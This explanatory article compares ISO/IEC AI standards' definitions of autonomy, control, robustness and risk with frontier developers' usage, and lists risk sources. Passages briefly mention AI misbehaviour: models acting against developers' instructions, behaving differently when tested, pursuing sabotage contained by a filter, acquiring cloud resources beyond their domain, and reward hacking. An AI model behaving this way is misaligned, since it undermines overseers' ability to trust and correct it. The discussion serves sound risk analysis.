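# ISO/IEC AI standards as a source of shared risk terminology

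## What are the ISO/IEC AI standards?

The ISO/IEC standards on artificial intelligence set out terms, guidance and requirements, agreed by national standards bodies, for organisations that build, supply or use AI systems. Three of them are relevant to how people describe AI risks. ISO/IEC 22989 (July 2022) defines vocabulary, ISO/IEC 23894 (February 2023) gives guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) sets requirements against which an auditor can certify an organisation. All three are consensus standards, which means the national bodies settled the text through drafts, comments and votes. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Many countries have adopted at least ISO/IEC 22989, so the standards are an obvious place to look for shared terms for AI risk.

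### ISO, IEC and their AI subcommittee

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are made up of national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, and draft their standards in technical committees. They share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) deals with AI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), JTC 1 proposed SC 42, the management boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal in November 2017, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018. SC 42 writes AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that cover products now containing AI. This advisory work is one reason to have a vocabulary that other committees can use.

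In December 2020 ISO counted six published standards from SC 42, with 31 countries participating and 16 observing. More recently ISO credited the subcommittee with 59 standards that contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, an indirect measure that still shows growth. Outside organisations that have joined as liaisons include the OECD, the European Commission, the Partnership on AI (a non-profit coalition) and MLCommons (a consortium that runs AI benchmarks). No AI developer is listed as a liaison in its own name. National bodies hold the votes, but they can nominate a company's staff as experts, whom ISO expects to act independently rather than as delegates of their country.

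### From proposal to published standard

The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure for developing a standard. Work starts with a proposal, usually accompanied by an outline or a first draft. The participating members, which are the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part, normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. The proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, commit experts to the work. Those experts write a working draft. When they agree on it, the committee circulates a committee draft to the national bodies for comment, by default for eight weeks. The committee must respond to every comment, and further drafts follow until the chair judges that the members have reached consensus.

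ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, reached by a process meant to reconcile conflicting arguments. It need not be unanimous. An objector has a right to be heard but no veto, and the committee's leadership decides whether an objection counts as sustained opposition.

Formal ballots follow. Every national body has 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If 40 bodies cast countable votes, 11 reasoned objections defeat the draft even if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour. A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise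 there is a final six-week ballot under the same two conditions, after which nobody may make technical changes.

These are the 2026 rules, and the three AI standards passed under earlier editions. An older ISO summary, for example, gives a simple majority as the threshold for approving a new proposal. But the basic process was the same, and it probably shapes the standards' wording. A definition has to survive objections from dozens of countries and industries, which favours broad terms over precise ones.

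The procedure is also slow. SC 42 formed an advisory group on a management system standard in October 2019 and approved the project plan for 42001 a year later. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. Under the current rules, a project lapses if it has not reached its final ballot within 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to 12 months.

Committees periodically review published standards and then confirm, revise or withdraw them. They can also amend part of a standard between reviews. BSI lists ISO/IEC 22989 as current but under review. According to DIN (2025), the first amendment adds terms relating to generative AI. DIN started its own project on the amendment in May 2024, and the enquiry on the draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) closed in November 2025. The catalogue entry for the European version gives March 2027 as the publication date. SC 42 registered a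 second amendment in October 2025, before it had finished the first.

### A vocabulary, a guide and a set of requirements

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) is ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary. It begins with definitions grouped by topic, from general AI terms through data and machine learning to computer vision. It defines an "AI system", for instance, as an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, forecasts or decisions for objectives that people have defined. About forty pages then explain concepts, roles and the life cycle of an AI system. SC 42 intended the document for drafting other standards and for communication between interested parties.

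ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) is a guide for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. Organisations can adapt it to their circumstances. Three annexes cover common objectives, common sources of risk, and how risk management fits with the AI life cycle. All three are informative, which in standards means that they only help and explain. To claim conformity, a user must meet the normative text.

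The third document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives. It follows the "Plan-Do-Check-Act" cycle used in quality management. ISO stresses that the standard covers the governance of AI across an organisation, not the details of particular applications. A certificate therefore attests to how a company runs its AI work, not to the safety of any one model. In 2022, SC 42 also agreed to hold a ballot on a companion standard for the bodies that audit and certify these systems.

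ISO/IEC 22989 has no normative references, so it can be used on its own. 23894 takes all its terms from other documents. Its AI terms come from 22989, and its risk terms come from ISO Guide 73 (a 2009 risk vocabulary) and ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), better known as ISO 31000. ISO points users of 42001 to 22989 for terminology and to 23894 for guidance on risk.

ISO 31000 is the general guideline on risk for organisations of any kind, and no one can be certified to it. A separate ISO committee on risk management, TC 262, maintains it, and ISO lists 62 participating members for that committee. SC 42 therefore does not control the basic risk terms it uses. In ISO/IEC 23894, it followed the clause structure of ISO 31000 and added remarks where AI seemed to call for them. For several of the general principles, such as the one that risk management should be structured and comprehensive,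 the entry on AI is only a statement that there is nothing to add.

ISO/IEC 23894 cites the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 by date, and under ISO/IEC rules only that edition then applies. TC 262 confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 but has since begun to revise it. Consultation on a committee draft opened in January 2026 and has since closed. If the new edition changes a definition, the old one will remain in force for 23894 until SC 42 revises 23894 itself.

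### The ISO 31000 process

The central process in ISO 31000, which ISO/IEC 23894 keeps, is a fixed sequence of steps. For example, suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding software flaws.

The first step is to set the *scope, context and criteria*. The developer decides what to assess (the bare model, say, or the product with its tools and users) and considers its own circumstances and the outside world. It also sets its risk criteria, the terms of reference it will use to judge how significant a risk is. For example, it might decide not to accept any realistic chance of a long outage at a hospital. It makes sense to set the criteria early, because criteria written after seeing the results are easy to adjust to suit them.

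In the next step, *risk identification*, the developer looks for risk sources, which are elements that can give rise to risk alone or in combination, and for the events and consequences that could follow. The model's ability to find flaws is a risk source, and so is open access to it. If criminals used the model to break into a hospital, the break-in would be an event, and cancelled operations, and perhaps deaths, would be consequences.

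In *risk analysis*, the developer estimates how likely the event is and how bad its consequences would be, taking controls into account. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code. The term does not refer here to people's ability to steer or stop an AI system. The estimate may be a number, but for rare events it is often a rough grade with considerable uncertainty.

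*Risk evaluation* means comparing that answer with the criteria. If the chance of a hospital outage remains realistic, the risk does not meet the developer's own criteria, and the developer has to act or examine the risk more closely.

In *risk treatment*, the developer acts on the risk. It can remove a source of risk by withholding the model, make the event less likely by admitting only vetted customers, or reduce the consequences by giving software makers time to repair the flaws first. It then has to judge what risk remains, and may need to return to the analysis. Consultation with the people affected, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout.

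This process requires each organisation to set its own criteria for how much risk is too much, but does not prescribe them.

### Threat models and frontier safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. Its developers mostly describe its most serious risks in their own documents, and two ideas from those documents come up often in the debate.

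A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm through an AI model, by which steps, and with what result. For example, a person with little training might ask a chatbot for help with laboratory problems, use its advice to grow a dangerous virus, and release the virus in a city. Another threat model might have no human attacker and start with a model that acts against its developer's instructions. In ISO 31000 terms, writing a threat model is a form of risk identification, and it provides much of the information used in risk analysis.

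A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. This is often a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers predetermined safeguards or decisions. A framework therefore combines risk criteria, assessment and treatment, which ISO 31000 keeps separate. A company can also write and change its framework alone, without a ballot.

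When developers define their terms in separate documents, they can use the same word to mean different things. Suppose two developers test equally capable models. Each model correctly answers 70 out of 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses, and each company uses the same filter, which stops 95 out of 100 dangerous requests. The first company uses "risk" to mean what the model could do without the filter, and reports a high biological risk. The second uses "risk" to mean the harm it still expects with the filter in place, and reports a low one. A regulator who compares the two reports will conclude that the first model is more dangerous, although every measurement was the same. Two reports of "moderate risk" can also hide a real difference between the models.

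With the ISO terms, the first company would have reported on a risk source and the second on the risk that remains after treatment. The regulator would then have seen that the findings do not conflict. The companies could still disagree on how much risk to accept, but common terms would show whether the disagreement is about the model, the filter or the criteria.

In a note to 23894, ISO/IEC acknowledge that international standards, too, define "risk" in significantly different ways, some counting good outcomes as well as bad, and that this often causes confusion.

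### Which texts are free

A shared vocabulary works only if the writer and the reader can look up the same definition. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, is the only text discussed here that is free. SC 42 supported a request to make it freely available in April 2023, and the AI Standards Hub, a British information site, now lists it as free to access. The other texts are for sale at the 2026 prices in the table.

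| Document | Kind | Pages | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | 60 | Free (April 2026) |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance | 26 | CHF 155 (March 2026) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements | 51 | CHF 225 (June 2026) |
| ISO 31000 | General guideline | 16 | CHF 135 (July 2026) |

The three texts that are sold cost 515 Swiss francs in total for 93 pages, excluding ISO Guide 73. Prices vary by seller because national bodies may republish the standards as their own. One Irish shop charges €149 before tax for ISO/IEC 23894.

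These sums are negligible for a frontier developer but matter more to a student, a journalist or a small charity that wants to check what a company meant when it cited a standard. Free previews help only a little. The preview of 23894 ends among the general principles, well before the annex on risk sources, which a writer of threat models would most want to consult. Readers then rely on summaries by consultants and law firms, and a summary that rewords a definition reintroduces the ambiguity the standard was meant to remove.

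ISO/IEC 22989 is free to read, but its copyright notice, like the one in ISO/IEC 23894, bars anyone from posting any part of the text on the internet or an intranet without written permission, unless implementing the standard requires it. As the notice is worded, a developer that wants to append the official definitions to its safety framework would need to get permission first.

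## How does ISO/IEC 22989 define risk, autonomy and control?

ISO/IEC 22989 takes its definition of "risk" from ISO 31000 and its definition of "control" from a standard on electric motor drives. It reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goals or area of use. Frontier developers usually use all three terms differently. The standard also has no entries for several words needed to write about AI risk, including "harm" and "safety".

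### How the standard arranges its terms

ISO/IEC 22989 sorts its definitions into seven groups, two of which contain almost all the risk-related terms. The group on AI in general has 35 entries, including AI system, AI agent, automation, autonomy and general AI. The trustworthiness group has 18, including control, controllability, robustness and risk.

Under ISO's drafting rules, a definition should be able to replace its term in a sentence. A reader can therefore substitute the definition for the term and check whether the sentence still means what its writer intended.

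The European standards bodies approved the text of ISO/IEC 22989 unchanged as a European standard in 2023. Their rules require the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including Iceland and Türkiye, to implement it. This requirement does not apply to AI companies.

### Agents, automation and autonomy

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and "takes actions to achieve its goals". On a plain reading, this is broad enough to include a thermostat, which senses the temperature of a room and switches on the heating to reach a target. Developers usually use the term much more narrowly, to mean a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor over many steps to finish a task.

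ISO/IEC 22989 uses the word "automated" in its definition of an agent and distinguishes it from "autonomous". A system is automated if it "functions without human intervention" under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" with no one outside the system stepping in, controlling it or overseeing it.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a bug in a program. Without help, the agent reads the code for ten hours, writes tests, tries several repairs and submits one that works. Under ISO/IEC 22989 the agent is automated but not autonomous, because the goal and domain of use stayed as the developer set them, though most developers would call this work autonomous. The agent would be autonomous in the standard's sense if it could also drop the repair and start a project of its own without anyone's approval.

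It would be a borderline case if the agent ran short of computing power, opened an account with a cloud company and moved its work there. Its goal would still be the repair, but it would arguably have left the domain in which the developer meant it to operate. The definition also depends on what a system is *capable* of, so a single episode like this in a test would be evidence of autonomy even if the agent never repeated it. An agent that has never done anything of the kind might still be capable of it, so it is much easier to show that a system is autonomous than to show that it is not.

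ISO/IEC seem to have chosen the narrow meaning of autonomy on purpose. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 24028, 2020) describes a robot as a mechanism "with a degree of autonomy". ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) instead describes a robot as an "automation system", and its passage on self-driving cars has the heading "Automated vehicles".

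Other ISO/IEC documents define autonomy differently. The *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working table from SC 42's working group on trustworthiness (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3), collects these definitions and compares terms across the subcommittee's standards and reports. TR 24028 calls a system autonomous if it follows its own rules "as the result of self-learning", and a note adds that such systems are not subject to external control or oversight. A 2020 report on testing AI-based systems defines autonomy as the "ability of a system to work for sustained periods without human intervention", which is almost exactly what developers mean by it. The agent that spent ten hours on a repair is autonomous under the testing report but automated under ISO/IEC 22989. Under TR 24028, its classification depends on whether anyone was in a position to control it. A writer who uses "autonomous"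 in an ISO/IEC sense therefore has to name the document.

ISO/IEC 22989 and AI developers use "autonomous" differently, which can mislead readers. If a developer reports that its model works autonomously for eight hours, a reader who knows only the standard may think the model chooses its own goals. If an auditor who follows the standard reports that a system is not autonomous, a reader used to developers' language may think a person approves each step. The second mistake is probably more dangerous, because the reader may wrongly trust a system that could do a great deal of damage before anyone looked at it.

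ISO/IEC calls the opposite condition *heteronomy*, in which a system operates "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight". The two conditions can occur together because heteronomy concerns how a system is operating, while autonomy concerns what it could do. For example, a model whose engineers watch every step is heteronomous, but it is also autonomous if it could change its goal whenever they looked away. Close supervision is therefore not evidence that a system lacks autonomy, and a risk assessment needs to consider both conditions.

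The definition of autonomy also fits badly with the definition of an AI system. An AI system works towards objectives that people have defined. Read literally, this excludes a system that has replaced those objectives with its own, even though many people would worry about such a system. ISO/IEC probably did not intend this, since there would be little reason to define autonomy in an AI vocabulary if no AI system could exercise it. The wording also allows a more generous reading, in which the system still counts as an AI system because people gave it its first objectives.

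### General AI

ISO/IEC 22989 uses "general AI", "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms for an AI system that addresses "a broad range of tasks" with "a satisfactory level of performance". Narrow AI, by contrast, focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem. A program that only looks for tumours in X-rays would be an example of narrow AI.

The entry doesn't specify how broad the range must be or who must be satisfied. A current chatbot can translate a contract, explain a proof, write a program and summarise a meeting, and many people find the results good enough to use. Many current models therefore arguably meet the definition once they are part of a product, and some probably met it when the standard came out.

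A note to the entry gives a stronger sense, in which AGI can perform every task that a human can. Developers and forecasters nearly always mean something closer to this, although they disagree on the details. So "AGI already exists" may be true under the definition but false under the note. If a company promised extra safeguards "once we have built AGI", the promise might already apply under the definition but not for years under the note.

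### Control and controllability

ISO/IEC 22989 defines control as "purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives", according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3. The wording comes from IEC 61800-7-1, a standard for electric drives. Control engineers use the word in this sense, for example when a circuit adjusts the current to keep a motor at a steady speed.

The ISO/IEC 22989 definition of "control" differs from the risk-management meaning, in which a control is a measure such as a filter. ISO/IEC 23894 uses both vocabularies but contains no rule for words that different documents define differently, so readers have to work out from context which meaning of "control" applies.

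Writers on AI safety use "control" in yet another sense, usually to mean people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some researchers also use "AI control" for safeguards that are meant to work even if a model tries to get round them.

The standard's nearest term for control is *controllability*, the property that allows "a human or another external agent" to intervene in how a system functions. The definition requires only that an agent can intervene, not that the intervention succeeds or comes in time. A system with a stop button that takes an hour to work would be controllable, even if the system could do all its damage in the first minute. The external agent could also be another AI system that supervises the first. The agent does not need permission, so a thief who steals a password and changes the system's instructions would also count as intervening. To describe a scenario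 in which people lose control of an AI system, a writer would need to add who can intervene, how quickly, and whether the system could prevent it.

### Robustness, predictability and trustworthiness

ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No system ever built meets this definition if "any" is taken literally. A more serious problem is that the definition covers performance of any kind, including unwanted performance. Suppose a criminal disguises a request for attack code as a school exercise. A model that writes good attack code however he phrases the request has maintained its level of performance. Developers would call this a failure of robustness, because they want the model's safeguards to withstand such tricks. The definition can accommodate this if a developer counts correct refusals as part of performance,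 but the developer must say so.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines predictability as a property that enables "reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". SC 42 adapted the wording from a report where it referred to the processing of personal data. A model that behaved well in tests but differently after release would have low predictability, because its users could not rely on their assumptions. This is about as close as the vocabulary comes to deception, but the term does not distinguish a model that misleads its testers from one that is hard to predict because it makes random mistakes.

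ISO/IEC 22989 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". The notes to the entry list a dozen example characteristics, including reliability, security, safety and accountability, and say that the selection depends on the context or sector. Trustworthiness also depends on whose expectations count. A model's customers may expect it to answer every question about viruses, while their neighbours, who are also stakeholders, may expect it to refuse some of them. The requirement of verifiability is of limited help, because ISO/IEC note that verification "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification". If the specification doesn't mention viruses, a successful verification is no evidence of how the model handles questions about them.

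The French translations of trustworthiness are inconsistent. The French edition, ISO/IEC's *Technologies de l'information — Intelligence artificielle — Concepts et terminologie relatifs à l'intelligence artificielle* (2022), in which the publishers corrected translation errors in December 2025, uses *crédibilité* for trustworthiness and *fiabilité* for reliability. The French title of TR 24028, however, uses *fiabilité* for trustworthiness. A French reader who moves between the two documents may think they are about different things.

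### How developers use the same words

No frontier developer has to use another's definitions, so the right-hand column of the table gives the terms' usual meanings in the field. A particular company may use them differently.

| Term | ISO/IEC 22989 | Usual sense among frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Engineered system that produces outputs for objectives people have defined | A model together with its tools, instructions, filters and interface |
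| AI agent | Automated entity that senses, responds and acts to achieve its goals | A language model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task |
| Automation | Working without human intervention under specified conditions | Handing over to a model work that people did before |
| Autonomy | Ability to change one's own goal or domain of use without outside control | Working for long periods without human help |
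| Heteronomy | Operating under outside intervention, control or oversight | Not in use; "human oversight" is the nearest phrase |
| General AI | Satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks | Ability to match people at most or all intellectual work |
| Control | Purposeful action on a process to meet specified objectives | People's ability to direct or stop a system; also safeguards against a model that resists |
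| Controllability | Property that lets a human or other external agent intervene | Whether a model accepts correction and shutdown |
| Predictability | Property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about output | How well people can forecast a model's abilities and behaviour |
| Robustness | Keeping up the level of performance under any circumstances | How well a model and its safeguards withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs |
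| Trustworthiness | Meeting stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | A loose term, often for honesty and reliability |
| Risk | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad | Chance and severity of harm; sometimes only the harm a model adds to existing dangers ("marginal risk") |

The terms whose meanings differ most are autonomy, general AI, control and risk, which are also the terms used most often in arguments about severe harm. The two senses of "AI system" are closer, since both cover more than the model alone.

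### Risk words that the vocabulary lacks

ISO/IEC 22989 does not define harm, hazard, threat or safety in its 35 general entries or its 18 entries on trustworthiness. The other groups of entries cover data and particular techniques. Yet the notes list safety as a characteristic of trustworthiness, and the note on risk mentions threats. Readers have to look up these terms in a dictionary or another document.

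The obvious document is TR 24028, in which ISO/IEC had defined all four:

| Term | Definition in TR 24028 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | ISO/IEC Guide 51 |
| Hazard | Potential source of harm | ISO/IEC Guide 51 |
| Threat | Potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm systems, organisations or individuals | No outside source given |
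| Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | ISO/IEC Guide 51 |

Guide 51 is for committees that put safety provisions into standards. Its definition of harm covers death, illness, damaged buildings and polluted rivers, but does not obviously cover a stolen election or the loss of political freedom, which some threat models include.

The status of these definitions is unclear. TR 24028 remains a published report, and in India the same text is a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But as a technical report it is only informative, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3 marks its entries for harm, hazard, threat, safety and autonomy as early working definitions that are now deprecated. The 2022 vocabulary has a replacement for autonomy but not for the other four terms.

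Neither document has an entry for misuse, capability, alignment or deception. TR 24028 defines "intended use", but describing misuse as any use outside it would group a harmless experiment with an attack on a power station, since the supplier may have intended neither.

The nearest entry to capability in ISO/IEC 22989 is performance, which it defines as a "measurable result". A model's performance can fall short of its capability when a test fails to bring out everything the model can do. For example, if a model scores 40 out of 100 on a hacking test and then 80 after the testers give it better tools, its performance has changed, but it probably had the ability from the start. Frontier safety frameworks often set capability thresholds for this reason, and a developer who replaced "capability" with "performance" would lose the distinction.

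The gap may partly reflect caution about describing software in human terms. ISO/IEC 22989 uses words such as "intelligence" and "understanding" but disclaims any intention to anthropomorphise AI systems, and a note adds that "knowledge" does not imply the act of understanding. "Deception" would need similar care because in ordinary speech it implies an intention to mislead, but that is more a reason to define the word precisely than to leave it out.

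### Two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC 22989 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". It takes this wording from ISO 31000, and the only changes it records are the removal of two commas from the notes. According to those notes, an effect is a deviation from the expected and can be positive, negative or both. Objectives can differ in kind and apply at different levels. People usually express risk in terms of risk sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood.

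Guide 51 instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. This definition excludes good outcomes and does not refer to anyone's objectives. Most frontier safety frameworks are closer to this meaning, since they cover deaths and damage.

ISO/IEC 23894 acknowledges the conflict in a note, which gives safety as an example of a field in which risk covers only negative outcomes.

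An example with invented numbers shows how far the two meanings can diverge. Suppose that after a company releases a model, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that attackers use it to cause a disaster that kills 5,000 people. Under Guide 51, the risk is that probability combined with that severity. If the company multiplies them, it gets

0.0001 × 5,000 = 0.5 expected deaths a year.

(The guide calls for a combination, which need not be a product. An accident that kills one person every second year also comes to 0.5, and most people would want to know which of the two they faced. It is better to report both figures as well as the result.)

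Now suppose the company's stated objectives are revenue, compliance with the law and a good reputation. It is worth $1 billion, and the lawsuits after a disaster would bankrupt it. Under the ISO 31000 definition it could record the effect on its objectives as

0.0001 × $1 billion = $100,000 a year.

This is a small amount for a company of that size. If the disaster killed 50,000 people instead of 5,000, the Guide 51 figure would rise to 5 expected deaths a year, but the company's figure would still be $100,000, because bankruptcy limits how much it can lose. Under this definition, the chance that the model sells better than forecast is also a risk, even though that outcome would be good for the company.

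ISO 31000 does not restrict objectives to commercial ones. If the company adopts the objective that its models should not kill anyone, the deaths become an effect on its objectives, and it can record the same 0.5 deaths a year as under Guide 51. ISO/IEC encourage this. They advise organisations to consider a system's "impact on the environment and stakeholders" in risk management, and to talk to outside groups about harms as well as benefits. TR 24028 defines a stakeholder as anyone whom a decision or activity can affect, which would include the 5,000 people.

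This reply is correct as far as the definition goes, so a company can describe public harm fully in ISO 31000 terms. But the company still chooses its own objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so its "should" is a recommendation. A reader can't infer those objectives from the word "risk" in the company's report, and would need a list of them or a plain statement such as "risk here means expected deaths among the public".

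Notes in two of the standards also differ on whether expected harms count as risk. Suppose a company forecasts three deaths a year from its product, and three people die. The notes to the ISO 31000 definition describe an effect as a deviation from the *expected*, and here there is none. The note on confusion in ISO/IEC 23894 describes risk as a deviation from the *objectives*, so if the objective was zero deaths, the deviation is three. Few risk managers would argue that a predictable death does not count.

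TR 24028 takes its definitions of harm, hazard and safety from Guide 51 but its definition of risk from ISO 31000. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so substituting the ISO 31000 definition of risk makes it freedom from an intolerable effect of uncertainty on objectives. By that definition, a product is unsafe if its sales might fall disastrously short of their target. A writer who uses TR 24028's definition of safety should also use Guide 51's definition of risk.

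ISO/IEC 22989 gives transparency two labelled definitions, one as a property of an organisation and the other as a property of a system. It could have done the same for risk, with one entry for effects on objectives and another for harm to people.

### What the amendments add

SC 42 registered the first amendment as a project in October 2023, according to the ISO/IEC catalogue. The amendment covers generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, code or other content). The German catalogue still listed the ISO/IEC text as a draft in June 2026, so its wording may change before publication.

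The ISO/IEC draft adds 17 entries, most of them technical, such as token, prompt, large language model and diffusion model (a type of network common in image generators). "Foundation model" is the most useful for discussions of frontier AI. It means an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks in one or more domains. This is close to the existing definition of general AI, except that it applies to models instead of systems and sets no standard of performance. The draft also defines "AI model" as a model used in an AI system, which gives developers a standard term for what they usually test.

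The trustworthiness group has no new entries, so harm, hazard, threat, safety, misuse, capability and deception would remain undefined. In a new passage under the societal impact heading, ISO/IEC describe alignment as the effort to ensure that an AI system's "use and outcomes" agree with human values, expectations and objectives. *Safety alignment* is the part of this effort that puts safeguards into the system and its use.

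Developers usually call a model "aligned" if its goals and behaviour are the ones its makers intended, whereas the draft's wording is about use and results. If a model had the goal of sabotaging its users but a filter blocked every attempt, its outcomes would be in line with human values, so it could count as aligned under the draft. Most safety researchers would call it a misaligned model with a good safeguard, and they would want to know what happens if the filter fails. The passage is therefore a modest step towards defining alignment, and it would blur the difference between an aligned model and a misaligned one that is well contained. That difference matters for threat models in which the model itself is the source of danger.

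The draft may also deal with some forms of misuse. A seller's catalogue summary of ISO/IEC's *Informationstechnik* (2025), the same draft under its German title, lists hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection among the draft's topics. A hallucination is an output without a basis in the source data. A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's safeguards, and in a prompt injection an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. For the attacks, the summary refers readers to ISO/IEC 27090, a document on cybersecurity threats to AI that was still in preparation.

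The German catalogue entry for the second amendment from ISO/IEC lists the project under Working Group 1, which is responsible for foundational standards. The entry gives only the title "Amendment 2", so it is not yet clear whether the amendment will deal with risk.

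## What sources of risk does ISO/IEC 23894 list?

Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894 lists seven common sources of AI risk: complexity of environment, lack of transparency and explainability, level of automation, machine learning, system hardware, the system life cycle and technology readiness. Annex A lists eleven objectives that these sources can affect. An organisation can combine entries from the two lists to describe a particular risk, such as a hiring model treating applicants unfairly because of gaps in its training data. Both annexes are informative, so organisations don't have to use them and can add sources of their own.

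### Where the annexes enter the process

Clauses 4, 5 and 6 of ISO/IEC 23894 cover the principles, framework and process for managing risk, as they do in ISO 31000. Eight of the twelve subclauses in clause 5 contain only a statement that the guidance in ISO 31000 applies, so ISO/IEC 23894 is of limited use without that standard.

Much of the advice specific to AI concerns how quickly the technology changes and how many people it affects. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to keep an inventory of where they develop or use AI, and warns that an AI system may affect people the organisation had not considered. If an AI system replaces an older one, the organisation can compare the risks of the two. For example, a hospital that wants a model to look for tumours in X-rays would compare the model's mistakes with those its radiologists already make. The standard also recommends particular care at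 the project level, because some AI technologies are complex, opaque and unpredictable.

Annexes A and B are mainly useful for risk identification. The Azerbaijani edition, AZSTAND's *İnformasiya texnologiyaları* (2024), is identical to 23894, and its contents page divides this step into five tasks: identifying assets and their value, risk sources, potential events and outcomes, controls, and consequences. Annex B helps a team find risk sources, while Annex A helps with assets and consequences because the team can use its list of objectives to see what could be lost. The assets need not belong to the organisation. Deussen, who edited the standard and was Microsoft's national standards officer in Germany, included assets of individuals and of society in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (2022).

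Annex C gives an example of how risk management steps could fit the life cycle of an AI system, from conception to retirement. A hospital, for example, might set its risk criteria before it buys or builds a system, check the training data during development, and look for new kinds of error once the model is in use.

### Risk sources, hazards, events and consequences

A risk source can lead to an event, which is an occurrence or change of circumstances. A consequence is the event's outcome for an objective. Suppose the developer of the hospital's model trained it only on images from new scanners. The lack of images from old scanners is a risk source. If the model misses a tumour in an image from an old scanner, the missed tumour is an event, and the patient's late treatment is a consequence.

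A hazard is a potential source of harm, which is a narrower idea than a risk source. The gap in the training data is both, because it could lead to a patient being injured. A shortage of engineers that might delay the model's next version is a risk source because it affects the developer's objectives, but few people would call it a hazard.

Some industries define hazards even more narrowly. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) cites ISO 26262-1, a road vehicle standard in which a hazard must come from a malfunction. But a car's camera model can miss a pedestrian even when nothing has broken, and the car industry now has another standard for situations that a working system cannot handle. The paper uses "AI hazard" for any underlying cause that stops an AI system from doing what it should. This is close to the ISO 31000 meaning of "risk source", so readers need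 to check which meaning of "hazard" a paper on AI uses.

### The seven sources

ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a free summary of the standard, lists the seven headings. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), an open-access article from Germany's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, is a good guide to what they mean. It covers five of the seven under very similar names and discusses many machine learning problems.

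*Complexity of environment* concerns the range of situations a system may meet. If there are too many to list in advance, the specification will have gaps, and the system may meet a situation its designers did not consider. According to *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, it is hard to build a robot arm that never reaches for a person, because people can look very different. An arm that only grips workpieces from a fixed list also protects the worker, but it is much easier to build and leaves far less for the system to get wrong.

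*Lack of transparency and explainability* combines two problems. A system lacks transparency if the people concerned do not get appropriate information about it. It lacks explainability if it cannot show them, in terms they understand, which factors led to a result. A developer could publish every detail of a large neural network and still be unable to explain one of its decisions. The main danger is that mistakes go unnoticed. If a bank's model rejects a loan because it misread the applicant's income, a clerk who sees only the rejection has no reason to correct it. However, models that people can easily understand often perform worse.

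*Level of automation* is the extent to which a system works without human supervision. When a highly automated system does something unexpected, people may notice too late or be unable to step in. Adding a supervisor may not solve this. A driver who has watched an automated car behave well for an hour may need several seconds to understand why it is swerving, which is too long on a motorway. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* classes all AI systems of its time as heteronomous because people chose the algorithm, the training data and the task, but a heteronomous system can still be highly automated.

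*Machine learning* is a source of risk because a model's behaviour comes from data instead of written instructions. Errors and gaps in the data become errors in the model, and a model that used to be right can become wrong. If a factory uses a model to decide how close a worker may stand to a machine, and then speeds the machine up, the sensors still measure distance correctly but the distances the model learned are too short. Engineers call this concept drift. In data drift, the inputs themselves change, for example because the factory has replaced a sensor. The German researchers also describe reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. In their example, a camera system earns rewards for detecting people, so it follows them and misses events elsewhere.

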